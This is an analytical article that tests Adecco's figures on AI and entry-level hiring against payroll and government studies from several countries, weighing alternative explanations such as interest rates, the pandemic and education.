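Unlike opinion surveys, Adecco's placement data can show whether companies are hiring fewer beginners, at least for the jobs Adecco fills. Machuel reports that in 23 markets over nine months, entry-level placements in AI-exposed functions fell 2.2% from a year earlier, while demand for highly skilled white-collar staff rose 28%. The nine months are probably January to September 2026, the three quarters for which Adecco had just reported results. He writes that entry-level hiring in exposed office work is under "real pressure", particularly in software and customer service.

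Placement records have some advantages over other evidence. Adecco knows about a placement as soon as it happens, so Machuel could publish figures within weeks, while official statistics often take months and usually cover one country at a time. A placement is also a job that somebody has started, whereas an advertised job may never be filled, and an executive who tells a survey that the company will hire may change their mind.

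But Machuel publishes only the two percentages. He doesn't give the number of placements, list the exposed functions, name the 23 markets or define "demand". He also doesn't say how entry-level placements changed in jobs that are not exposed to AI. Adecco's quarterly results don't provide this information either, because they divide revenue by business, region and service, and each of those categories includes both beginners and experienced staff.

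A small change in a small number of placements can easily be chance. If each placement happened independently and the labour market stayed the same, a total of about 10,000 placements a year would still often rise or fall by up to 2.8% from one year to the next. A total of 100,000 would rarely change by more than 0.9%. A fall of 2.2% would therefore stand out from chance only if Adecco had made more than about 16,000 of these placements. It may well have made many more, since it works on a very large scale. But placements are not independent. One client can order 500 call centre workers at once, and losing that order would cut a total of 20,000 by 2.5%.

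### The missing comparison

Adecco reports that placements in entry-level jobs exposed to AI fell 2.2%, but the most important omission is the figure for other entry-level jobs. If those placements fell 5%, exposed jobs did 2.8 percentage points better, and AI would be an unlikely explanation for the decline. If they rose 4%, exposed jobs did 6.2 points worse, and AI would be a serious possibility.

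Adecco's growth gives a rough idea of which case is more likely. Revenue in its staffing business rose 6.6% in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and 4.7% in the third. If placements grew at a similar rate, placements of beginners in exposed jobs lagged behind the rest by about 7 to 9 percentage points. Revenue is an imperfect guide because it also rises when wages go up or assignments get longer, but these two factors would have to explain a large part of the growth to close the gap.

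Even a gap of that size would not show that AI caused it. Adecco Group's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) attributes much of the company's growth to industries such as car making, logistics, and food and drink, which need many workers in factories and warehouses. Office placements would have lagged behind in such a year even without AI. A fairer test would compare beginners in exposed and unexposed jobs within the same country and industry. Banque de France's *Generative AI* comes closer to this, using records of young people's permanent hires, and finds that these fell more in exposed occupations.

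### Why the 2.2% and the 28% do not add up to anything

Machuel presents the two figures as "both realities" that employers need to keep in mind. The figures don't show that the gains far outweigh the losses, though a reader could easily take them that way. Each percentage has to be multiplied by the number of jobs it applies to, and Machuel gives neither number. As an invented example, suppose Adecco made 100,000 entry-level placements in exposed jobs in the first year.

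| Highly skilled jobs in the first year | Change in highly skilled jobs (+28%) | Change in entry-level placements (−2.2%) | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | +1,400 | −2,200 | −800 |
| 20,000 | +5,600 | −2,200 | +3,400 |

The two changes cancel out when there are about 7,900 highly skilled jobs, or roughly one for every 13 entry-level ones. Adecco would know immediately whether its own number is above or below that.

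The example also assumes that both figures count the same thing, which they may not. Machuel says "placements" for beginners and "demand" for highly skilled staff. In May, he told investors that demand from Adecco's largest clients had risen 20% and the number of positions it filled for them had risen 25%. Demand there must mean the jobs clients asked Adecco to fill. If it has the same meaning in Fortune, the 28% counts requests and the 2.2% counts hires. Requests for highly skilled people are often hard to fill, and an employer can give the same vacancy to several agencies, each of which will record it as demand.

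Adecco's revenue is another reason to think the 28% is not a rise in hiring. A 28% rise in highly skilled placements should be easiest to see in LHH's professional recruitment business, which finds experienced staff for clients, and in Akkodis, which supplies engineers and IT consultants. Revenue from LHH's recruitment business fell by 6% in the first quarter. It grew by 1% in the second, according to Adecco Group's results announcement (2026), and by 6% in the third, as EconoTimes reports, which leaves almost no growth over the nine months. Akkodis's revenue was also roughly flat.

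The figures could be consistent if the growth came through the general staffing business, which also places office workers, or in markets where LHH and Akkodis are small. The 28% could also apply to a small number of jobs. Until Adecco explains the 28% figure, it is better evidence that clients are asking for more highly skilled people than that they are hiring them.

The two groups also differ in experience. Machuel compares beginners in exposed jobs with highly skilled office staff in all jobs, many of whom are exposed to AI too. A senior software engineer, for example, works with AI as much as a junior one. The comparison is therefore mainly between levels of experience. To show that AI hurts beginners in particular, Adecco would have to publish the same measure for junior and senior staff in both exposed and unexposed jobs.

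### Other reasons for a fall in placements

Machuel told Reuters in July that some companies were using AI as a cover for job cuts caused by weak performance, restructuring or other problems, according to ARY News' *Adecco Group says AI will not trigger employment collapse* (2026). The same report cites Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that competes with LHH in helping laid-off workers, which found that employers had blamed AI for nearly a quarter of US job cuts so far that year. Only 1.4% of people in layoff plans gave Adecco that reason. Machuel's scepticism about layoffs is reasonable, and it should apply equally to a fall in Adecco's own placements.

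An uncertain economy is the most obvious alternative explanation. Companies that are unsure about next year tend to stop hiring permanent staff first, because temporary workers are easier to let go. Adecco Group told investors that its permanent placement revenue was already falling by 7% in the third quarter of 2025, and it fell 7% again in the first quarter of 2026. Temporary staffing revenue rose 5% that quarter, according to Adecco Group's *Q1 2026 Results* (2026). Machuel said in May that clients "do not want to bet on recruiting permanently". Permanent placement was growing again by the third quarter of 2026.

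This shift could produce a fall of about 2.2% even if AI had no effect. If permanent jobs made up 30% of entry-level placements in exposed functions and fell 7%, while temporary ones stayed level, the total would fall 2.1%. The true share is unknown, and permanent hiring was improving by the end of the period, so this calculation shows only that the shift could have a large enough effect to matter.

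Spain provides some evidence that AI is not the main thing holding back permanent hiring. Adecco's permanent recruitment there was growing by 8% in the first quarter, which Machuel put down to the strong Spanish economy. Yet Spanish employers can buy the same AI as everyone else, and 91% of Adecco's Spanish respondents say they use AI agents. The growth covers jobs of every kind, however, so beginners in Spanish offices may not have shared in it.

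Adecco's own performance has the opposite effect, because a company that is taking business from rivals will report better placement figures than the market as a whole. Its staffing business outgrew its main competitors by 2.1 percentage points in the first quarter and by 0.6 points in the second. If Adecco's lead was the same for beginners in exposed jobs, its competitors' placements of those workers fell by roughly 3% to 4%.

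Adecco has also become better at filling the jobs it receives. For its largest clients, filled positions rose 25% while demand rose 20%, so it filled about 4% more jobs than it would have at the previous year's success rate (1.25/1.20 = 1.04). If it improved as much in entry-level exposed jobs, a 2.2% fall in placements would mean that employers' requests fell by about 6% (0.978/1.04 = 0.94). The 2.2% could therefore understate how much employers have cut back, although the 4% comes from one quarter and one group of clients.

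Adecco credits AI with part of this improvement. It told investors that its AI agents had saved recruiters about 20% of their time and that AI was helping it win business. AI may therefore be reducing how many beginners clients want while raising the share of those requests that Adecco can fill. The placement total combines both effects, and nobody can separate them without knowing how many requests clients made.

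Adecco's placements can also fall because clients hire the same people without its help. A bank that once paid Adecco to find junior analysts may now screen applicants itself, perhaps with its own AI. Adecco would then make fewer placements even if just as many graduates found work. This is a particular risk with office jobs exposed to AI, because companies receive plenty of applications for them and need an agency less than they would to find a welder.

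Outsourcing raises a similar problem inside Adecco. Outsourcing revenue in its staffing business rose 16% in the first quarter. A client might hire 40 temporary call-centre workers through Adecco one year and pay Adecco to run the call centre the next. Depending on how Adecco counts, those 40 people could drop out of the placement data while doing the same work. Customer service is one of the two areas Machuel singles out, and companies have outsourced it for decades.

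### Adecco's figures for Switzerland

Adecco and the University of Zurich also compile the Swiss Job Market Index, which tracks job vacancies across Switzerland and shows much larger falls. Vacancies in administrative work fell by 17.4% a year between 2023 and 2025, according to kmu.admin.ch's *Sharp decline in administrative jobs in Switzerland* (2025), an article on the Swiss government's website for small businesses. At that rate, they fell by about a third in two years.

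The index gives detailed results for customer service, which Machuel does not. Adecco Group (2025) reports that vacancies for office workers who deal with customers, such as call centre staff and receptionists, fell by 30.6% a year, or just over half in two years (0.694 × 0.694 = 0.48). Vacancies for general office staff and secretaries fell by 24.8% a year, and those for accounting, payroll and warehouse management by 18.1%.

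The decline continued in 2026, though more slowly. Vacancies in sales, administration and commercial occupations were down 20% in 2025 (kmu.admin.ch, *Artificial intelligence begins to weigh on the labor market*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 they were down 13% on a year earlier, while Swiss vacancies overall fell only 0.2% (kmu.admin.ch, *Employment*, 2026). The Fortune article lacks this kind of comparison, which suggests that exposed office work is doing much worse than other work.

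The Swiss figures support Machuel's contrast between beginners and experts less well. The steepest Swiss fall in that quarter, 18%, was in highly qualified science and engineering jobs. Experience and advanced degrees did not protect these workers, though AI may not be the cause, since Swiss drug and machinery makers also faced American tariffs. Among administrative jobs, vacancies for senior staff and project managers fell by 25% a year, slightly more than those for secretaries.

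None of this proves the 2.2% wrong. Switzerland is a small country and may not be among the 23 markets. The Swiss figures cover vacancies at all levels of experience, and companies can advertise fewer jobs while still filling nearly as many. Adecco could also have gained placements in a shrinking market. But Adecco's own index shows a fall in office vacancies in its home country that readers would not expect from the Fortune figure alone.

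### What rival staffing firms report

Adecco's two largest rivals also describe pressure on beginners and play down the idea of mass unemployment. In a June 2026 World Economic Forum article, Myriam Beatove Moreale, head of human resources at the Dutch staffing company Randstad, and Isabelle Leliaert wrote that AI was putting entry-level career paths "under strain" and that its effect on hiring was most visible there. They also wrote that Randstad was putting more emphasis on the human side of work instead of fearing displacement.

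A year earlier, an executive at the American company ManpowerGroup told the news agency AFP that predictions of imminent mass unemployment were probably overblown, according to SpaceDaily's *AI's arrival at work reshaping employers' hunt for talent* (2025). The executive was speaking at a trade fair where ManpowerGroup was running a contest for start-ups, including one that planned to hire out AI agents in place of people.

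These statements agree with Machuel's but add little to his evidence, because they are executives' judgments, not counts of placements, and all three companies make money by putting people into jobs. A statement from a staffing company that was bad for its business would be more informative, as would a rival's figures on the same measure as Adecco's for the same months.

Other evidence suggests that AI affects experienced workers as well as beginners. In *AI and employment*, written for a South African technology site, Gibson (2026) describes a report that found a growing decline in vacancies in the occupations most at risk from AI, including jobs that require several years' experience. This conflicts with Machuel's account if his 28% includes many jobs in those occupations. If most of the growth is elsewhere, for example among lawyers or specialists in regulation, both findings could be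 right.

### Whether a fall of 2.2% is "real pressure"

The figure alone is too small to justify the phrase. For every 1,000 beginners Adecco placed in exposed jobs in 2025, it placed 978 in 2026. Few people looking for those jobs would have noticed the difference, and one client's bad year can cause a drop of that size at a staffing company.

The phrase makes more sense if the fall came after others. A year-on-year figure covers only the latest change. If placements had dropped 15% in 2025, for example, another 2.2% fall would leave them 17% below their 2024 level (0.85 × 0.978 = 0.83). Beginners would be right to call that pressure, even though most of the fall had happened the year before. Swiss vacancies followed roughly this pattern, with smaller falls in 2026 after very large ones. Machuel gives no earlier figure for the 23 markets, so we can't tell from the placement data whether the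 same thing happened there.

An average could also hide serious trouble in the two areas he names. If software and customer service made up a fifth of entry-level exposed placements and fell 15%, while the other four fifths rose 1%, the total would fall exactly 2.2%. "Real pressure" would then be a fair description of software and customer service but would be misleading if applied to exposed office work in general.

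Machuel probably has reasons for the phrase beyond this one number. He told Reuters in July that some entry-level jobs were disappearing, and Adecco's recruiters hear from employers every day. He also argued that cutting junior jobs would damage companies' supply of future experts, and that companies should redesign those jobs so that AI complements them. That is sensible advice for employers as a group, but a single company can let its competitors train juniors and hire them a few years later. If enough companies do this, entry-level hiring will fall.

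Adecco's records are consistent with pressure on beginners but are weak evidence for it. The rough comparison with Adecco's growth and the large falls in Swiss office vacancies both suggest that the 2.2% decline understates the problem. However, the slump in permanent hiring could explain the whole decline. Adecco could make its case much stronger by publishing separate placement figures since 2022 for software and customer service, and for beginners in jobs that AI barely affects.

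## What payroll and official records show about AI and jobs

Adecco's placement records cover only the jobs that Adecco fills. Machuel's larger claim that AI is reshaping work without erasing it is about whole economies, and payroll companies, statistics offices and central banks have much better records for testing it. Those records support his claim on total employment, but they give more cause for worry about young people starting out in office work than his article does.

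### The evidence in Adecco's white paper

In its announcement of the Altermind white paper, Adecco Group cites high employment and low unemployment in OECD countries, the stable share of US jobs that are exposed to AI, and a study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

The study is probably *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), in which Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues use data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Successful firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so the economists predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4% and did not reduce employment. This is good evidence that AI is not rapidly replacing workers, but a firm's headcount doesn't show whom it employs. A firm could stop hiring graduates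 and keep its older staff longer without changing its headcount.

Adecco Group also says 1.9 million new AI-related jobs appeared between 2022 and 2025. Its footnote cites an article whose title gives 1.3 million, and Adecco does not explain the difference. Both numbers are counts of new jobs, with no subtraction for jobs that AI may have removed.

The OECD's employment rate of 72.1% is the strongest of these figures, but it could easily hide job losses among people starting their careers. For example, a country might have 1,000 people of working age, of whom 721 have jobs, including 60 aged 22 to 25. If six of those 60 lose their jobs, the employment rate falls from 72.1% to 71.5%. If seven people in their sixties then put off retirement, it rises to 72.2%, a new record. The unemployment rate can miss the problem too. A graduate who starts a master's degree because nobody is hiring usually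 isn't officially counted as unemployed, and one who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

### How economists compare exposed jobs with the rest

Nobody can observe how many people companies would have hired without AI, so economists mostly compare jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A widely used exposure score for occupations comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, and counts half if this would require extra software. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which eight count in full and six count half, scores (8 + 3)/20, or 55%.

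The economists then rank occupations by score, divide them into groups and track employment in each group. If the exposed jobs do worse, AI is a possible reason. But this assumes that employment in the groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs, often for graduates, while the least exposed include cleaning, building and care work. Anything else that hurt office jobs after 2022 would look like an effect of AI.

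Comparing workers of different ages in the same occupation helps. If companies simply needed fewer accountants, 45-year-old accountants should be hurt along with 23-year-olds. This check is also imperfect, because struggling companies tend to stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and beginners depend on hiring.

People also move between the groups. When a graduate takes a café job because no office would hire them, employment is lower in the exposed group and higher in the comparison group, so one missing office job counts twice in the gap between them.

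### Young workers in American payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. All three economists work at Stanford University, and ADP supports the laboratory there that publishes their research.

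They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. If that fifth began with 20% of all jobs, it would have ended with about 19.6%. Adecco's description of AI-exposed jobs as having a "stable share" is therefore correct, though incomplete.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left their employment in the most exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

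The 19% is a shortfall relative to a comparison group, so its size depends on that group. In the extreme case where all the growth in less exposed jobs came from young people who would otherwise have worked in offices, and neither group would have grown without AI, the shortfall would be 11%.

These results also show how a national average can hide the problem. The exposed occupations employed 57% of the age group in November 2022. If the age group's employment in them had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, there would be about 12 more jobs for every 100 young workers employed at the start. But the age group makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the sample, so the missing jobs equal little more than 1% of all jobs in it.

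The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Departures fell at least as much in those jobs as in the least exposed ones, so a rise in dismissals cannot explain the gap. Pay changed little, although the records cover base salaries and not bonuses or shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how people use AI as well as where they could use it. They used data from Anthropic, which sorts conversations with its Claude models by whether Claude replaces a person's work or assists with it. Occupations where replacement was more common lost more young workers, with young people's employment about 10% lower for each standard deviation of this measure (a typical difference between occupations). Assistance had no clear link with young people's employment, but employment among workers over 40 was slightly higher where it was more common. This fits Machuel's advice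 to design junior jobs so that AI complements them. But the study compares occupations, so it does not show that a company could save its junior jobs by redesigning them.

Earlier versions of the paper put the gap at 13% and then 16%, after adjusting for how individual firms were doing. The 19% figure doesn't include that adjustment, so comparing it with the earlier ones can make the trend look steeper than it is. Without the adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by 4 percentage points in about a year.

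### Hiring in France, Canada and Sweden

French records show a similar pattern among young people. Antonin Bergeaud, Antoine Bertheau and colleagues studied hiring and departures between January 2019 and March 2026 for the Banque de France and the business school HEC. They had a language model rate how well AI could perform the tasks of more than 1,500 occupations, taking into account expertise, physical presence and human contact. Permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen by 28.3% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The 20.8-point gap shrinks with age, to 3.8 points among older workers.

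Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at about 75,000 permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations. If that figure represents the whole 28.3% fall, about 20,000 of those hires would have been lost even if hiring had fallen only at the rate seen in the least exposed occupations. AI and other factors that particularly affect exposed jobs would account for the remaining 55,000 or so.

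Fewer young people also left these jobs. Departures fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. With these changes, an occupation that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would hire 72 and lose 77. Its workforce would shrink by five a year, but people looking for a first job would find 28% fewer openings.

The fall in departures makes the cause harder to identify, because two explanations could each account for fewer hires and fewer departures. AI may have led companies to hire less, which left their staff with fewer jobs to move to. Or workers may have stayed put because the economy was uncertain, which left companies with fewer places to fill.

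In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was behind the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), found that vacancies had fallen at a similar pace in exposed jobs and other jobs, but that the number of programmers under 30 had stagnated.

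In France, jobs exposed to AI and jobs not exposed to it both declined, but the exposed jobs fell almost four times as much. AI is unlikely to be the direct reason that building firms and restaurants hire fewer young people, so it probably doesn't explain the whole decline. It could still explain part of it.

*Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026), from Örebro University in Sweden, links the overall decline in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. It also reports that in AI-related fields, young people are finding it harder to get work while employment among older workers is rising. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) found that early-career employment also fell more in AI-exposed groups in both the United States and the EU, before they adjusted for what was happening at individual firms.

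### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

*Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, argued that the Stanford diagnosis was flawed and proposed rising interest rates as an alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Borrowing became more expensive, and companies that cut back usually start with new hires.

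Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. They used firms with records back to 2018 and compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed.

| Adjustment | Growth in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed fifth against least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
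| Opportunities to work from home | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points lower |
| All three together | 8.0 points lower |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the results in the table. Jobs that depend heavily on interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss a software company that could expand only while borrowing was cheap. The timing is a better argument against interest rates as the explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

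Hiring during the pandemic is another possible cause. Exposed jobs, which people could often do from home, boomed compared with others in 2020, so a later fall could have been a return to normal. In the ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaked in mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. The fall had cancelled the boom by about November 2022, so a return to normal doesn't explain the remaining 17 points.

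The result barely changes without computer occupations and shrinks only slightly without technology firms, so overhiring by technology companies does not fully explain it either. However, Frank, Sabet and colleagues found that some AI-exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT (*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, 2026).

Education is the most serious difficulty, because adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap. After all three adjustments, the 95% range runs from about 19 points lower to 3 points higher, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

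It is unclear whether economists should adjust for education. They should if the pandemic damaged graduates' education, or if companies wanted fewer graduates for some other reason unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so a degree may be part of what makes a young worker easy to replace. Adjusting for education would then remove some of AI's effect from the estimate. The effects of education and AI exposure are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI.

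Researchers also still disagree about the role of remote work. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce the result with payroll records.

Finally, the ADP firms may not be typical. The sample contains only firms that survived the whole period, and their employment grew faster than employment in national statistics. Few have under ten employees, so some of the missing junior jobs may have moved to new, small businesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar trends when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's records contain few small firms in either case.

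Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey result could be due to chance. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly match, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the government changed how it weights its survey. The 19% is reasonable evidence about offices like those in Adecco's worker survey, but it should not be applied to all young Americans.

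### Firms that use AI

If AI is the cause, firms that use it should change their hiring more than firms that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tested this with the career histories of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply relative to that at other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall came from slower hiring, as in the ADP records.

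This links the decline to AI more directly than comparing occupations does. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been planning to rely on fewer, more experienced people. Firms that advertise for AI specialists are also unusually committed to AI, so the result may not apply to firms that just buy chatbot subscriptions for their staff.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect of chatbots on either, and its estimates rule out average effects of more than about 2%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when workers mostly had chatbots, not agents. Average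 pay and hours among employed people also don't measure how hard it is to get a job.

The Banque de France found that French firms that report using AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. This is evidence against large job losses at those firms, but it is weaker evidence about beginners, for the same reason as the study of European firms that Adecco cites.

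At the ADP firms, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the American states where people use Claude most, and by less in the states where they use it least. This only suggests that AI played a part, because the states with the most Claude use may also have more technology companies.

### Whether AI is closing the first step of careers

These results make the strongest case for blaming AI when taken together. Employment in exposed jobs has weakened for young people in several countries, but mostly not for older workers. In the United States, the gap between the two groups has kept widening, and it is largest where people use AI to replace work. Neither interest rates nor the end of the pandemic boom explains the pattern of ages, occupations and timing well on its own.

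Several smaller causes may together explain most of the employment gap for young workers, leaving little to attribute to AI. A general slowdown in hiring hurts the young most, and it may hurt future office workers more than others because they usually finish their studies later. The other causes are weaker demand for graduates and a shift to remote work. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say of AI's role, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." The French treasury is also cautious about total employment. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) finds that too little time has passed, and too few firms have adopted AI, for studies to determine the overall effect.

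AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but the evidence does not yet show how much. AI can also reduce hiring without doing anyone's work. Machuel told Bain & Company that the "AI narrative" had to some extent slowed permanent recruitment, which means that some employers are waiting to see what AI will do. Others, including Microsoft, HSBC, Amazon and Standard Chartered, are cutting staff as they shift investment towards AI, according to *AI will not trigger employment collapse* (2026), a Reuters report in the Oman Observer. Employers that are only waiting could start hiring again, while those that have automated the work have no reason to.

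### How Adecco's figures compare

Adecco's figures and these studies both show total employment holding up and entry-level hiring in exposed work weakening, but Adecco's show a much smaller decline. The French fall of 28.3% over 40 months works out to about 9.5% a year. Adecco reports a fall of 2.2% in a year, close to the rate of about 2.3% in France's least exposed occupations.

The contrast is smaller in relative terms. French hiring fell about 7 percentage points a year faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and Adecco's placements of beginners in exposed jobs may have lagged behind its overall growth by a similar amount. Adecco's temporary jobs and its gains from competitors may therefore have softened a decline that was otherwise much like the French one. This comparison is rough because the French figures cover only people in their twenties hired on permanent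 contracts in one country.

Adecco is more optimistic about experienced workers, reporting that demand for highly skilled office staff rose 28% in a year. At the ADP firms, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 10% in three and a half years. Client requests can grow faster than employment, but the payroll records don't show growth on the scale Adecco reports.

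The pressure also seems broader than Machuel describes. He singles out software and customer service, and INSEE's *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026) supports him on software, finding that IT employment is declining in both France and the United States. But the most exposed French occupations also include translators, journalists and people who prepare economic and financial studies, and the American gap hardly changes when computer jobs are left out.

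### Adecco's four scenarios

The white paper predicts that AI will follow earlier technologies such as electricity in "ultimately expanding employment and raising real wages". It also describes four ways the labour market might develop.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Flourishing Economy | AI raises productivity and creates jobs, and workers keep learning new skills |
| Capital Rules | Automation displaces routine work before new opportunities restore demand for workers |
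| Walled Garden | Employment stays stable, but dependence on a few AI platforms makes it harder to change jobs and holds back wages |
| Deus Ex Machina | Highly autonomous AI and robots replace workers on a large scale |

Adecco Group calls Deus Ex Machina the scenario least consistent with current evidence. That is correct for employment up to mid-2026, but it is weaker as a forecast because Adecco Group also says that few firms have built AI into their main work. If so, the small effect on total employment may be a poor guide to what will happen once they do. AI agents have also improved a great deal since companies made most of the hiring decisions in these records.

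For young office workers, the evidence looks more like the beginning of Capital Rules. Employers do not seem to expect a quick recovery either. Genre and Parpais report for the Banque de France that French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

Even if the white paper is right about the long run, "ultimately" can mean decades. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen reported that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Wages later caught up, but many people who worked through that period did not live to benefit.
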